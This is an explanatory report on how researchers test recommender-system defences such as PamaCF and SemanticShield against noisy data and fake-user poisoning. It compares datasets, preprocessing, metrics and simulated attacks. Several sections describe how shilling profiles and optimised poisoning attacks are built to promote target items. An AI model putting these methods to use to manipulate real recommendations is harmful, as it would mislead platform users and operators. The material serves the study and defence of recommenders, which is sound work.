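# Testing recommender systems against noisy and malicious data without agreed benchmark datasets

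## What a recommender robustness test measures

A recommender system is software that chooses which products, films or news stories to show each user. Most recommenders learn from records of what people have clicked, bought or rated. Anyone with an account can add to those records, so they contain accidents as well as deliberate fraud, and researchers have published many defences meant to keep recommendations steady despite both. In a robustness test, a researcher checks whether a defence works by deliberately corrupting a dataset, training a recommender on it and measuring what has changed. Researchers have not agreed on how to run these tests.

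Two recent defences were each reported to outperform their rivals, but their results can't be compared directly because they measure different things. Both were tested on MIND, a public dataset of news reading, against a simulated bandwagon attack, in which fake users click on popular articles and on the one the attacker wants to promote. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training method called PamaCF, which cut the share of users who had a promoted article among their top 50 recommendations from 0.169% to 0.016%. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced a detector that caught 100% of the fake users and wrongly flagged 0.22% of the genuine ones.

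These figures cannot show which defence is better. PamaCF removes no users, so it has no detection rate. Li and colleagues did not report how often the promoted articles still reached readers. The two papers also have no rival defence in common, so the results cannot be compared indirectly through a third method.

### How a recommender learns

Suppose a table records which of five films each of five people has watched. A 1 marks an interaction, and a blank means only that none was recorded. A blank doesn't necessarily mean the person dislikes the film, because people don't click on everything they would like.

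| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D | Film E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | | |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | | | |
| Chloe | | 1 | 1 | | |
| Dev | | | | 1 | 1 |
| Eva | 1 | | | 1 | |

A very simple recommender could choose a film for Ben by giving every other person a weight equal to the number of films they share with him. Each film Ben has not seen then scores the total weight of the people who watched it. Ana shares two films with Ben, Chloe and Eva share one each, and Dev shares none. Film C scores 3, film D scores 1 and film E scores 0, so the recommender chooses film C. This method is called collaborative filtering, and it uses the behaviour of similar people instead of knowledge of the films.

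Now an attacker adds two fake accounts, each with a viewing history of films A, B and E. Both accounts share two films with Ben, so film E's score rises to 4 and it takes first place. Mistakes can affect scores in the same way. If Eva clicked on film A by accident, film D's score for Ben depends entirely on that one click.

Working recommenders replace the counting with trained models. Matrix factorization gives every user and item a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and predicts a user's interest in an item by multiplying their embeddings entry by entry and adding up the products. LightGCN, a graph-based model, treats users and items as points in a network with interactions as the links. SASRec, a sequential model, takes a user's interactions in order and predicts the next one.

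A common training rule, Bayesian personalized ranking, takes a user u, an item i that u has interacted with and an item j that u has not, and adjusts the embeddings to shrink

−ln σ( s(u,i) − s(u,j) )

where s is the predicted score and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The expression is small when i scores well above j. Training adds it up over a great many such triples, and a triple from a fake account counts exactly as much as one from a real customer.

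*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) calls the recommender under attack the victim model and divides defences into those that filter the data and those that make training more resistant. SemanticShield filters the data by picking out users with suspicious behaviour, then having a language model judge whether each one is real from the titles and descriptions of the items they clicked. PamaCF makes training more resistant by repeatedly shifting the embeddings in the direction that most increases the error, within a limit set for each user, and training the model to rank well despite the shift.

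### What corrupts the data, and when

The fake accounts and Eva's stray click differ in intent. *Robust Recommender System* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2023), a survey since extended to papers from 2025, separates malicious attacks from natural noise, such as accidental clicks and gifts bought for somebody else. Attackers concentrate on chosen items, while misclicks are scattered, and only attackers can change tactics when they learn of a defence.

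Attacks and accidental noise also seem to do different kinds of damage. In the survey's own experiments on MIND, a bandwagon attack lowered SASRec's ranking accuracy by about 2.5%, while random misclicks at a rate of 10% lowered it by 16%. The amounts of corrupted data were not equal, so the gap doesn't show which problem is worse. But an attacker who wants to promote one article doesn't need to spoil everyone's recommendations, so a test that measures only overall accuracy can miss most of the attack's effect.

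Some researchers use "robustness" more broadly. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) groups natural noise with sparse and imbalanced data. *RGRecSys* (2022), which presents a testing toolkit, also covers performance on sub-populations and on data whose distribution has shifted. The survey by Zhang and colleagues excludes work that deals only with bias or sparsity, because it defines robustness in general as stable recommendations when part of the data is corrupted.

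Training-time corruption alters the records a model learns from, while inference-time corruption alters the input a finished model receives when it makes a recommendation, such as a user's latest clicks. Most research concerns training-time corruption, largely because of how collaborative filtering works. A matrix factorization model, for example, stores one embedding for each user. A new click has no effect until the model is updated, and a new user has no embedding, so there is little to corrupt at inference time. Sequential models are more exposed because they take recent history as an input.

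### The formal definition

The survey by Zhang and colleagues defines robustness for training-time corruption. Split a dataset into a training set T and a test set S. Let M(T) be the performance on S of a model trained on T, and let Δ be a corruption of the training set. The recommender is robust if

|M(T) − M(T + Δ)| ≤ δ for every Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest corruption size considered, and δ is the largest change in performance the tester will accept. The test set stays the same, so any change in performance comes from the training data.

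In the inequality, M can be any score, and the size of Δ can count fake users, added interactions or altered ones. Researchers have made very different choices. *Investigating the Robustness of Sequential Recommender Systems Against Training Data Perturbations* (2023) altered the sequences of all users, whereas earlier work had altered a single interaction in the whole dataset. The definition also treats T as clean, but real base data already contain an unknown amount of noise and fraud, so in practice a test measures the effect of adding more.

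An experiment can prove that a recommender is not robust by finding one attack that moves the score by more than δ, but it cannot prove robustness for every attack because there are too many to test. In the five-film example, one fake account could hold any of 31 combinations of films. The version of MIND used to test PamaCF has 36,214 articles and an average of about 145 interactions per user, so a single fake account of that length could be filled in more than 10^400 ways. Zhang and colleagues tested PamaCF against four attacks, only three of them on MIND because the fourth ran out of memory, and repeated each setting five times.

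Mathematics can close the gap in special cases. The survey describes a method that approximates the worst possible corruption for factorization machines, one family of recommender, but leaves it out of the experimental comparison because it applies only to that family. The PamaCF paper proves that, for a simplified recommender with a single item and under stated conditions, adversarial training gives a lower error than ordinary training even with fake users in the data. This result does not put a ceiling δ on the damage.

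### One test from base data to score

Zhang and colleagues followed a fairly typical procedure to test PamaCF on MIND. They sampled users from the dataset and dropped users and items with fewer than 10 interactions, which left 141,920 users and about 20.7 million interactions. They put 80% of each user's interactions into the training set, kept the rest for testing, and set aside a tenth of the training set for choosing the models' settings.

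The team then created the attack themselves, as researchers usually have to, because data with fake users in them are not readily available, as Cheng and colleagues point out. The team chose five unpopular articles as target items and generated fake users on a budget of 1%, which is about 1,400 accounts if the budget is a share of users. The simulated attacker did not know the victim model's design or parameters.

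Next they trained matrix factorization on the corrupted data, once without a defence and once with each defence. They tried learning rates from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and, for PamaCF, ten perturbation strengths. Finally they calculated the percentage of genuine users who had a target article in their top 50, leaving out those who had already clicked on it, and averaged over the targets and the five runs. The drop from 0.169% to 0.016% means a promoted article reached roughly 23 people instead of 240.

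Each step involved a choice, and Li and colleagues made most of them differently.

| Choice | PamaCF on MIND | SemanticShield on MIND |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the sample | 141,920 | 50,000 |
| Victim model | Matrix factorization | LightGCN |
| Attacks | Three, including bandwagon | Six, including bandwagon |
| Attack budget | 1% | Fake users equal to 1% of genuine users |
| Target items | Five unpopular articles | Five random articles |
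| Attack examples given to trained detectors | Random attack only | All six attacks |
| Main scores | Target HR@50 and target NDCG@50 | Detection rate and false alarm rate |

A detector's score depends partly on the attacks it was trained on. GraphRfi, one of the detectors that Zhang and colleagues compared with PamaCF, was trained only on random attacks, and against the bandwagon attack on MIND it did no better than having no defence. SemanticShield was trained on examples of every attack in its main test. It also caught at least 96% of the fake users in two attacks it had not been trained on, so training on the same attacks does not fully explain its success.

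The choice of target item can set the baseline against which an attack is measured. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) reports that on MovieLens-1M, a dataset of film ratings, popular target items had an HR@20 of 0.0871 before any attack and unpopular ones 0.0026, with the same matrix factorization model. Training length also affects the results. The survey by Zhang and colleagues notes that long training pushed matrix factorization's target scores so low that the defences became hard to compare, so the team used the training length from an earlier paper.

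Testing newer kinds of recommender involves further choices. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026) identifies eight sources of variation in its robustness results and warns against relying on a single attack success rate. One source is time. Nearly all the attacks and defences built up gradually before levelling off, so early and late measurements would differ.

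### HR@k and NDCG@k

Most tests score a list of k recommendations against items held back from training. Suppose k is 5, the test set contains three items for some user, and the recommender's list includes two of them, in first and fourth place.

The hit rate, HR@5, is 1 for this user because at least one held-out item appears in the list. It would be 0 otherwise, and the reported score is the average over all users. Normalized discounted cumulative gain, NDCG@5, also depends on where the hits appear. A hit at rank r adds 1/log₂(r + 1), so this list scores 1 + 0.43 = 1.43. A perfect list would have the three held-out items in the first three places and score 1 + 0.63 + 0.50 = 2.13. NDCG@5 is the first score divided by the second, or 0.67. If the second hit moved up from fourth place to second, NDCG@5 would rise to 0.77 and HR@5 would stay at 1.

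These formulas follow *Quality Metrics in Recommender Systems* (Tamm, Damdinov and Vasilev, 2021), but usage varies. The survey by Zhang and colleagues defines HR@k as the fraction of test items that appear in the list. Others call this recall, and it is 0.67 here. Tamm and colleagues also found a software library that computed hit rate as the average number of hits, which would be 2 for this user.

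Target HR and target NDCG apply the same formulas to the item an attacker is promoting, so a low value means a good defence. They can change independently of accuracy. Li and colleagues found that undefended LightGCN kept 99.74% of its ordinary HR@50 on MIND, averaged over six attacks. If the performance M is HR@50 and δ is one percentage point, the undefended model meets the limit on that average, however many readers saw the promoted articles.

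Scores also depend on how many items the test ranks. *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2023) saves computation by ranking each held-out item against 100 random items the user has not interacted with. Random guessing would put the held-out item in the top 10 about 10% of the time. Among the 36,214 articles in PamaCF's version of MIND, it would do so about 0.03% of the time.

### Dataset, protocol and software

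A standard could specify the dataset, the test protocol or the software, but specifying one would leave the others free to vary. Robustness papers use more than 50 datasets, and agreeing on one would not be enough to make their results comparable. PamaCF and SemanticShield both use MIND, and their results are still not comparable. Even the survey and the PamaCF paper, which have the same lead authors, prepared MIND differently. The survey dropped users with fewer than five interactions, and the PamaCF paper dropped those with fewer than ten.

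A protocol would specify how to prepare and split the data, which attacks and victim models to use, how much to tune each method and what to score. Recommender researchers struggle with such choices even in tests without attacks. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025) reports that papers rarely disclose how they prepared their data, and *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026) cites findings that weak baselines, poor tuning and inconsistent protocols can mislead researchers about progress. Robustness tests have the same problems, and researchers must also decide how to design the attack.

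Software can change the result even when everything else is the same. Tamm and colleagues gave identical predictions to ten libraries, and all ten agreed on precision and recall. Of the seven that computed HitRate@20, however, six returned 0.475 and one returned 1.15. Values of NDCG@20 ranged from 0.08 to 0.463, and a bug produced the highest. *Evaluating the performance-deviation of itemKNN in RecBole and LensKit* (2024) traced part of a disagreement between two widely used libraries to how they computed the perfect list for users with fewer than k rated items. The scores still differed after the researchers changed LensKit's formula to match RecBole's, so they had to compare how each library implemented the recommender itself.

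## The datasets used, and how preparation changes them

Robustness researchers have many public datasets to choose from, and most are used in only a few papers. Zhang and colleagues found that nearly half of the 50-odd datasets in the papers they surveyed appear in only one paper. About 20% appear in more than three, and only three datasets appear in more than ten. According to the survey's list, those three are Yelp (24 papers), MovieLens-100K (19) and MovieLens-1M (17). MIND, the news dataset used for the PamaCF and SemanticShield results, appears in six papers. The survey's lead authors wrote five of those six, and two of the five appear to be versions of the same paper.

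Other recommender research also uses many different datasets. *Exploring the Landscape of Recommender Systems Evaluation* (Bauer, Zangerle and Said, 2023) reviewed 57 papers on evaluation methods and found 65 established datasets, 43 of which appeared in only one paper. It concluded that this makes a direct comparison of methods "hardly possible". The choice of dataset can also change which method performs best. The review describes a comparison by Latifi and colleagues in which simple nearest-neighbour methods matched or beat BERT4Rec, a neural sequential model, on smaller datasets, while BERT4Rec performed better on larger ones.

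### What the common datasets record

GroupLens Research publishes datasets of film ratings from the MovieLens website in several sizes. MovieLens-100K covers seven months in 1997 and 1998, MovieLens-1M covers people who joined in 2000, and MovieLens-20M runs from 1995 to 2015. The 100K and 20M releases contain only people who had rated at least 20 films, so a tester can't use them to see how a defence treats newcomers. The Netflix dataset has over 100 million star ratings from about 480,000 customers, collected between 1998 and 2005. Apart from the ratings, it has little more than dates, film titles and release years, so it offers very little item information to a defence like SemanticShield, which judges accounts partly from item descriptions.

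The Amazon and Yelp datasets come from settings closer to those where fraud is profitable. The Amazon data contain product reviews with star ratings, text and helpfulness votes, along with prices, descriptions and images. The Yelp data contain reviews of local businesses, along with friendships between users, check-ins and photos. Both have few reviews per user, with averages of 4.0 for Amazon and 3.5 for Yelp according to Cheng and colleagues. Writing a review takes some effort, so these datasets probably contain few of the stray clicks that denoising methods are meant to catch.

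Last.FM data record what people listened to on a music service, and MIND records what people read on the Microsoft News website. Both capture behaviour but not opinions, so a tester can't tell whether someone regretted a click, whereas a low star rating at least gives a hint. None of the six standard releases labels fake users or mistaken interactions, although separate collections with fraud labels exist.

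### One name, several datasets

Two papers that name the same dataset may have used quite different data. The table compares the survey's figures with those of the PamaCF paper and two other projects. *RecAD* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) presents a software library for testing attacks and defences. *How Dataset Characteristics Affect the Robustness of Collaborative Recommendation Models* (Deldjoo, Di Noia and colleagues, 2020) studies whether the data themselves make attacks easier. Density is the number of interactions divided by the number of possible user–item pairs, which is 11 out of 25, or 44%, in the five-film example.

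| Dataset | Source | Users | Items | Interactions | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | Zhang and colleagues | 6,040 | 3,900 | 1,000,209 | 4.25% |
| MovieLens-1M | Wang, Ye and colleagues | 5,950 | 3,702 | 567,533 | 2.58% |
| Yelp | Zhang and colleagues | 1,987,897 | 150,346 | 6,990,280 | 0.0023% |
| Yelp | Wang, Ye and colleagues | 54,632 | 34,474 | 1,334,942 | 0.071% |
| Yelp | Deldjoo and colleagues | 25,677 | 25,778 | 705,994 | 0.11% |
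| Last.FM | Zhang and colleagues | 980 | 1,000 | 1,293,103 | Not defined |
| Last.FM | Wang, Ye and colleagues | 1,892 | 17,632 | 92,834 | 0.28% |
| Last.FM | Deldjoo and colleagues | 120,175 | 521,232 | 25,285,767 | 0.040% |
| MIND | Zhang and colleagues | 1,000,000 | 161,013 | 24,155,470 | 0.015% |
| MIND | PamaCF paper | 141,920 | 36,214 | About 20.7 million | 0.40% |

The densities in this report are calculated from the counts of users, items and interactions, because published densities can be wrong. Wang, Ye and colleagues report a density of 0.257% for their version of MovieLens-1M, a tenth of the density their own counts give. The published figure makes their film data look almost as sparse as their Amazon games data, which has a density of 0.216%.

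Their version of MovieLens-1M also has 432,676 fewer interactions than the survey's. They kept only users and items with at least 10 interactions, but this filter can account for no more than 2,592 of the missing interactions. It removed 90 users and at most 198 films, each with fewer than 10 interactions left at the time. Some other step must have removed the rest. Discarding low ratings could explain the difference, but only the filter is described in the note under their table.

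"Last.FM" refers to at least three separate releases. The survey describes Last.FM 1K, the listening history of 992 people between 2005 and 2009, with about 20 million records. The survey's table has 980 users and 1.29 million interactions, so somebody had already trimmed the data. The trimmed data still has more interactions than the 980,000 possible pairs of users and items, so some must be repeat plays. Density has no clear meaning until the tester decides whether to count repeat plays of a song once or separately. A second release, HetRec 2011, has 1,892 users, and Deldjoo and colleagues used a third, LFM-1b. Zhang and colleagues list the Deldjoo study under their 980-user entry, so the number of papers per dataset overstates how much data those papers share.

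Amazon datasets require even more detail to identify. Amazon's data were released in 2013, 2014 and 2018, the survey lists 29 product categories, and some versions include only users and products with at least k reviews. "Amazon-Book" could refer to any of several datasets unless the paper gives the year and k.

### Dropping inactive users and rare items

Most of these differences come from what researchers do to a dataset after downloading it. They often begin by removing users and items with few interactions, and one removal can lead to another. Suppose a tester requires at least two interactions for every person and every film in the five-film table. Only Dev has watched film E, so it is removed. Dev now has only one film left, so he is removed too. That leaves Eva as the only viewer of film D, so the film is removed. Eva then has only film A, so she is also removed. Ana, Ben and Chloe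 remain with films A, B and C, and density has risen from 44% to 78%.

A tester who applied the rule once would have removed only film E and stopped at 50%. A paper's description of dropping "users and items with fewer than 10 interactions" could refer to applying the rule once or repeatedly.

The attacker in the example promoted Film E, which the filter removed, so nobody can run that attack on the filtered table. In real datasets too, filters remove the items whose recommendations are easiest to distort. Matrix factorization learns an item's embedding from that item's interactions, so 50 fake reviews will largely determine the embedding of a restaurant with three genuine reviews but would barely affect that of a restaurant with 3,000. A filter with a minimum of 10 reviews leaves only restaurants with at least 10 genuine reviews in the test.

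Removing inactive users can also remove items. The average Yelp user has 3.5 reviews, so many of a small restaurant's reviewers may have written only a few. Once a filter removes them, the restaurant may fall below the threshold too, as film D did. The users it removes are also the ones the recommender has the least data about. Ben has watched two films, so two fake accounts that copied both were enough to change his top recommendation. Someone with 50 films would be harder to imitate, so a test on active users is weak evidence of how well a defence protects people like Ben.

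Filtering can remove most of a dataset. If Wang, Ye and colleagues started from the same Yelp release as the survey, they kept 2.7% of the users and 19% of the interactions, which raised density about 30-fold. The filter would also have removed any fake accounts already in the data that had only a few reviews, so it may have changed the amount of fraud in the base data before the test began.

Filtering also changes the simulated attackers' profiles. Cheng and colleagues point out that testers usually give a fake user about as many interactions as an average real one. That means three or four reviews per fake account on the full Yelp data and about 24 on the filtered version. A longer profile gives a detector much more to examine, but it also connects the target item to more of the real catalogue.

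### Sampling, and turning ratings into clicks

Large datasets are slow to train on, so many testers use a sample. Zhang and colleagues warn that this makes experiments hard to repeat and can lead to unfair comparisons. The sampling method also matters. Choosing users at random keeps each person's history complete but leaves fewer interactions for every item. If a tester kept 5% of Yelp's users, the average business would go from 46 reviews to about two, and a filter requiring at least 10 reviews would then delete most businesses. Filtering before sampling would leave a very different set. Choosing interactions at random shortens everyone's history, so formerly active users look like new ones.

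Many recommenders need implicit feedback, but MovieLens, Netflix, Amazon and Yelp contain explicit ratings. Cheng and colleagues describe two ways to convert ratings. The tester can ignore the rating values and count every rated item as a positive interaction, which turns a one-star review into a sign of interest. Or the tester can keep only ratings above a threshold, which loses data and treats a disliked film as if the person had never seen it. The right threshold also depends on the rating scale. A 4 is a good rating on MovieLens but a poor one on Book-Crossing, where ratings go up to 10.

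Converting ratings to interactions can change the attack too. In a love/hate attack, each fake user gives the target item the highest rating and a random set of other items the lowest. If the tester counts every rating as an interaction, the fake users appear to like all of those items, and the recommender learns to associate them with the target. If the tester keeps only high ratings, each fake user is left with a single interaction. Almost nothing then links the fake users to real ones, and a minimum-activity filter at this stage would remove every fake user. A paper could describe both tests the same way, as a love/hate attack on MovieLens-1M.

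### Random and time-based splits

The tester then decides which interactions to train on and which to hold back. A random split ignores dates, so the model can learn from events that happened after the ones it has to predict. If someone watched a film in March and its sequel in June, the sequel might end up in the training set and the original in the test set. With a time-based split, the model trains on everything before a cutoff and is tested on what came later, which is closer to what a working recommender has to do.

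A time-based split has a particularly large effect on news datasets, because articles are soon out of date. Many of the articles that people read after the cutoff will have no clicks in the training set, so matrix factorization can't learn useful embeddings for them. Testers have to leave those articles out or use a model that also uses their text. Matrix factorization has the same problem with users who joined after the cutoff. A time-based split can therefore remove new users and items even when the tester applied no activity filter.

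The split also affects what a tester has to specify when simulating an attack. With a random split and a model that ignores time, fake accounts don't need dates. With a time-based split, the tester must decide whether the accounts appeared years before the cutoff or in the last week, and whether they acted together. A sequential model also needs an order for each fake user's clicks.

When a dataset with natural noise is split at random, misclicks end up in both the training and test sets, and those in the test set count as correct answers. If Eva's accidental click on film A were in the test set, a recommender would score a hit for suggesting a film she never wanted. A denoising method that correctly learned to avoid such suggestions would get a lower accuracy score.

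### Density, size and attack success

Preparation also changes the strength of an attack whose budget is a percentage of users, which is a common way to set it. Call the numbers of users, items and interactions |U|, |I| and |R|. If every fake user interacts once with the target item, a budget of b adds b × |U| interactions to it. An average item has |R| / |I| genuine ones. The first number divided by the second is

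b × |U| × |I| / |R| = b / density

On the survey's version of MovieLens-1M, a 1% budget gives the target film 60 fake interactions, about a quarter of what an average film has. On the full Yelp data, the same budget gives a business 19,879 fake reviews, or 428 times the average. On the version of Yelp used by Wang, Ye and colleagues, it gives 14 times the average. For MIND, the ratio is about 67 on the full data and 2.5 on the PamaCF version. Holding back interactions for testing and tuning raises the PamaCF ratio to about 3.4, because all the fake users go into the training set but only some of the genuine interactions do. So two papers can both report a 1% attack on Yelp when one attack is 30 times stronger than the other by this measure.

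This ratio is a reason to expect attacks to work better on sparse data, and Deldjoo and colleagues tested whether they do. They took many smaller samples from MovieLens-20M, Yelp and LFM-1b to vary the data while keeping the recommender and the attack the same. They used three recommenders: user-kNN, which relies on similar users, as in the five-film example; item-kNN, which relies on similar items; and a form of matrix factorization. They ran six types of shilling attack against each, for a total of 97,200 simulations, or 1,800 for each combination of dataset, recommender and attack if divided equally.

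For every simulation the team calculated six characteristics of the data. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Recommender Systems*, a doctoral thesis with a chapter on the same study, gives the formulas. Three describe the structure of the data:

size = log₁₀( |U| × |I| / 1000 )

shape = log₁₀( |U| / |I| )

density = log₁₀( |R| / ( |U| × |I| ) )

Two more are Gini coefficients, which run from 0 when all items (or all users) have equally many ratings to 1 when a single one has them all. The sixth is the standard deviation of the rating values. The team then fitted a linear regression to predict how much the attack raised the target item's hit rate:

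rise in target HR@k = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + … + θ₆x₆ + error

Here x₁ to x₆ are the six characteristics, and each θ shows how the rise changes with one of them while the others stay fixed.

The six characteristics explained more than 65% of the variation in attack success for every combination. The fit was best for matrix factorization on Yelp, at over 85%, and worst for user-kNN on LFM-1b, at 66% to 67%. Attacks were less effective on larger or denser datasets. They were more effective when there were more users per item, which Deldjoo and colleagues suggest is because the target has fewer competing items to overtake. All three effects kept their direction when the team pooled the datasets, with p-values below 0.001.

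The distribution of ratings mattered less consistently. The Gini coefficients were mostly significant for attacks on matrix factorization on Yelp and LFM-1b, and the spread of rating values was generally not significant. These results are useful when preparing a dataset because filtering and sampling directly change its size, shape and density.

The percentages describe variation within one combination of dataset, attack and recommender, so they don't show that the data matter more than the choice of attack. Size, shape and density come from the same three counts, and a filter changes all three at once. A filter that raises density (which weakens attacks) usually makes the dataset smaller (which strengthens them), so one would have to use the regression to weigh the two effects against each other. The six attacks follow fixed procedures, and the recommenders are older and simpler than LightGCN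 or SASRec. The team left deep learning models and newer attacks for later work.

*Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings* (2020) partly checks these findings by altering a model's embeddings instead of adding fake users. Higher density again reduced the damage, as did having fewer users per item. The effect of size was reversed, with less damage on smaller datasets. Two kinds of test therefore support the density result, but the effect of size may depend on what the attacker corrupts.

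The same researchers found that dataset characteristics affected models with adversarial training less than they affected undefended ones. If that also holds for fake-user attacks, a defence will appear more effective on sparse data, where attacks harm the undefended model more. A tester could then make the same defence look weaker by filtering the data more heavily.

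## How attacks by fake users are simulated

After preparing the base data, the tester creates a profile for each fake user, listing items with a click or rating for each, and adds these profiles to the training data. The damage depends on how well the simulated attack is designed as well as on the defence, so a recommender may do well in the test only because the attack was weak.

### The parts of a fake profile

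A fake profile has up to three parts: the target item, selected items and filler items. The attacker chooses the selected items deliberately, usually because the people they want to reach like those items. Filler items make the account look active and give it something in common with real users.

Four classic attacks differ in how they fill the last two parts. Suppose a film site has six films with 714 ratings in total, averaging 2.9 out of 5. An attacker wants to promote film F, and each fake user also rates three other films. The last four rows of the table show one fake profile from each attack.

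| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D | Film E | Film F (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre | Comedy | Horror | Horror | Drama | Drama | Horror |
| Genuine ratings | 300 | 60 | 50 | 200 | 100 | 4 |
| Average rating | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Random attack | | 3 | | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Average attack | | 4 | | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Bandwagon attack | 5 | | | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Segment attack | | 5 | 5 | 1 | | 5 |

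In a random attack, the attacker chooses filler items at random and rates them close to the site's overall average rating. In an average attack, the attacker rates each filler film close to that film's own average instead. The fake user then agrees with most genuine users, but the attacker has to know those averages. A bandwagon attack adds the most popular film as a selected item, so that the fake user shares a rated film with as many people as possible. A segment attack aims at one group, here horror fans, by giving other horror films the highest rating and the filler items the lowest.

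These attacks are about twenty years old. Wang and colleagues credit the random and average attacks to a 2004 paper by Lam and Riedl. *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2002 paper by O'Mahony and colleagues among the earliest work on attacks with fixed recipes. O'Mahony's group published a fuller analysis of robustness in 2004, and Burke and colleagues described the segment attack in 2005.

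Converting ratings to clicks changes these profiles, as it does with the love/hate attack. If every rating in the table counts as a click, the random and average attacks become identical. If only ratings of 4 or more count, the random attack leaves a click only on film F, while the average attack leaves clicks on films B and F.

An attack's name doesn't fully describe its fake profiles either. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Huang, Mu and colleagues, 2021) simulates a bandwagon attack in which only three of each fake user's 30 filler items come from the most popular tenth of the catalogue. The other 27 are chosen at random, so most of the profile is built as it would be in a random attack.

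Huang and colleagues also measured how much of an attack's effect comes from fake users rating the target item. On MovieLens-100K, with fake users equal to 5% of genuine ones, a random attack raised the target's HR@10 from 0.25% to 0.78%. The same attack had no effect when the fake users no longer had to rate the target. The team's own optimised attack still raised HR@10 to 0.64% without this requirement, compared with 1.51% with it, possibly because its search often picked the target anyway.

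### Optimised attacks

An optimised attack has no fixed recipe. The attacker searches for the profiles that do most to promote the target item in a particular recommender. Let T be the genuine training data, F the fake data and θ the recommender's parameters. The attacker's problem has two levels:

choose F to maximise A( θ*(F) )

where θ*(F) is the θ that minimises L( θ ; T ∪ F )

Here A is a measure of the attack's success, such as the target HR among genuine users, and L is the recommender's training error. F can contain at most m fake users, each with at most n interactions. The attacker chooses F in the first line, and the second line describes the recommender's training. The two are hard to separate because the attacker can't tell how well a set of fake profiles will work without knowing what the recommender will learn from them.

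In the five-film example, retraining only means recounting shared films, so an attacker with one fake account could try all 31 possible profiles. A neural recommender has to be trained again for every trial, and Huang and colleagues estimate that a direct search could take thousands of steps for each fake user. The hit rate is also a poor guide for the search, because it doesn't change until the target enters somebody's list. They therefore replaced it with a quantity that changes gradually as the target's score approaches that of the lowest-ranked item in each user's list. They also retrained a stand-in model once per fake user instead of after every small change to a profile.

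Because of approximations like these, an optimised attack is only the best one the search found. A defence that works against it could still fail against a stronger attack found by a better search.

Attackers rarely have access to the victim model, so many optimised attacks use a surrogate, a recommender the attacker trains as a substitute. Using the same model for both makes the test close to a worst case, while using different models also tests whether the attack transfers. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* compared the two setups on MovieLens-1M with an optimised attack called RevAdv. The surrogate was either LightGCN or WRMF, a form of matrix factorization for implicit feedback. Against LightGCN, the attack raised the target HR@20 by 1.15 percentage points with a LightGCN surrogate and 0.74 points with a WRMF surrogate. Against WRMF, the increase was 1.29 points with a WRMF surrogate and 0.89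 points with a LightGCN surrogate.

The paper's own method, SharpAP, tries to make attacks transfer better by adding a third level to the optimization problem. Before each update to the fake profiles, it shifts the surrogate's parameters slightly in the direction that hurts the attack most. It then updates the profiles against this shifted model, so that they depend less on the details of the original surrogate. With WRMF as the surrogate and a matrix factorization model trained with Bayesian personalized ranking as the victim, RevAdv alone raised the target HR@20 from 2.94% to 3.33%, and adding SharpAP raised it to 4.34%. A defence tested only against RevAdv would therefore have faced an attack with little more than a quarter of the effect achieved with SharpAP.

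Some attackers train a neural network to write the profiles. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces fake users while another tries to tell them from real ones. Each improves by competing with the other, which should make the fake profiles hard to detect. In *Practical Cross-System Shilling Attacks with Limited Access to Data*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) found little sign of this when they tested AUSH, an attack of this type, against a separate detector. On FilmTrust, a small dataset of film ratings, about 24% of the users that the detector flagged under AUSH were fake, compared with 23% under a random attack.

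Other attackers learn by trial and error. They add fake users, check what the recommender now shows and adjust the fake profiles. PoisonRec, one of the six attacks used to test SemanticShield, works this way. The result depends on how many attempts the tester allows and how often the recommender retrains, so a simulation with unlimited attempts may overstate the threat to a site that updates its model once a week.

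### What the attacker knows

Researchers describe attacker knowledge as white-box, grey-box or black-box, but they don't all define these terms the same way. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses "black-box" for an attacker who has part of the training data. The table compares five settings.

| Test | Label | Training data the attacker has | Knowledge of the victim model |
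|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, main test | White-box | All | Design and settings |
| Huang and colleagues, transfer test | Grey-box | All | Type of model, but not its exact layers |
| *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* | Grey-box | All | None |
| Mao and colleagues | Black-box | Part | None |
| Zeng and colleagues | None given | At most 10%, plus data from other sites | None |

An attacker in the second row knows much more than one in the third, although both have the same label. Even Zeng and colleagues' attacker, who has the least data, knows how many users and items the site has and which users have interacted with the target.

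Losing access to data weakens some attacks more than others. When Huang and colleagues hid 70% of the MovieLens-1M ratings from the attacker, the optimised attack's HR@10 fell only from 0.99% to 0.92%. The bandwagon attack had been the best of the simpler attacks, at 0.80%, but it fell below the random attack's 0.69%. This makes sense because a bandwagon attacker has to know which items are popular, while a random attacker only needs a list of items.

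### Goals, target items and victim models

Wang and colleagues separate attacks that try to spoil a whole system from those that promote or demote particular items. Many tests cover only promotion. Huang and colleagues argue that an attacker can demote an item by promoting others, and Zeng and colleagues say that attackers can reverse the goal of a promotion attack. Reversing the goal is harder with click data because a fake user cannot give a low rating.

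An attacker may also want to reach only some users. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* includes a test on MovieLens-1M in which the attacker promotes films to the 1,705 women while trying not to affect the 4,309 men. The score is the women's hit rate minus the men's. For popular target films, the LightGCN recommender had a gap of 5.8 percentage points before any attack, and the RevAdv attack widened it to 8.2. The attack therefore added 2.4 points, which the final score alone would not show.

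Researchers also disagree about which items are easiest to promote. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* concludes that unpopular items are harder to promote, but Huang and colleagues report much larger increases for unpopular items than for random ones. On their Last.FM data, an attack with 5% fake users made random targets appear in about 10 times as many lists and unpopular targets in about 54 times as many.

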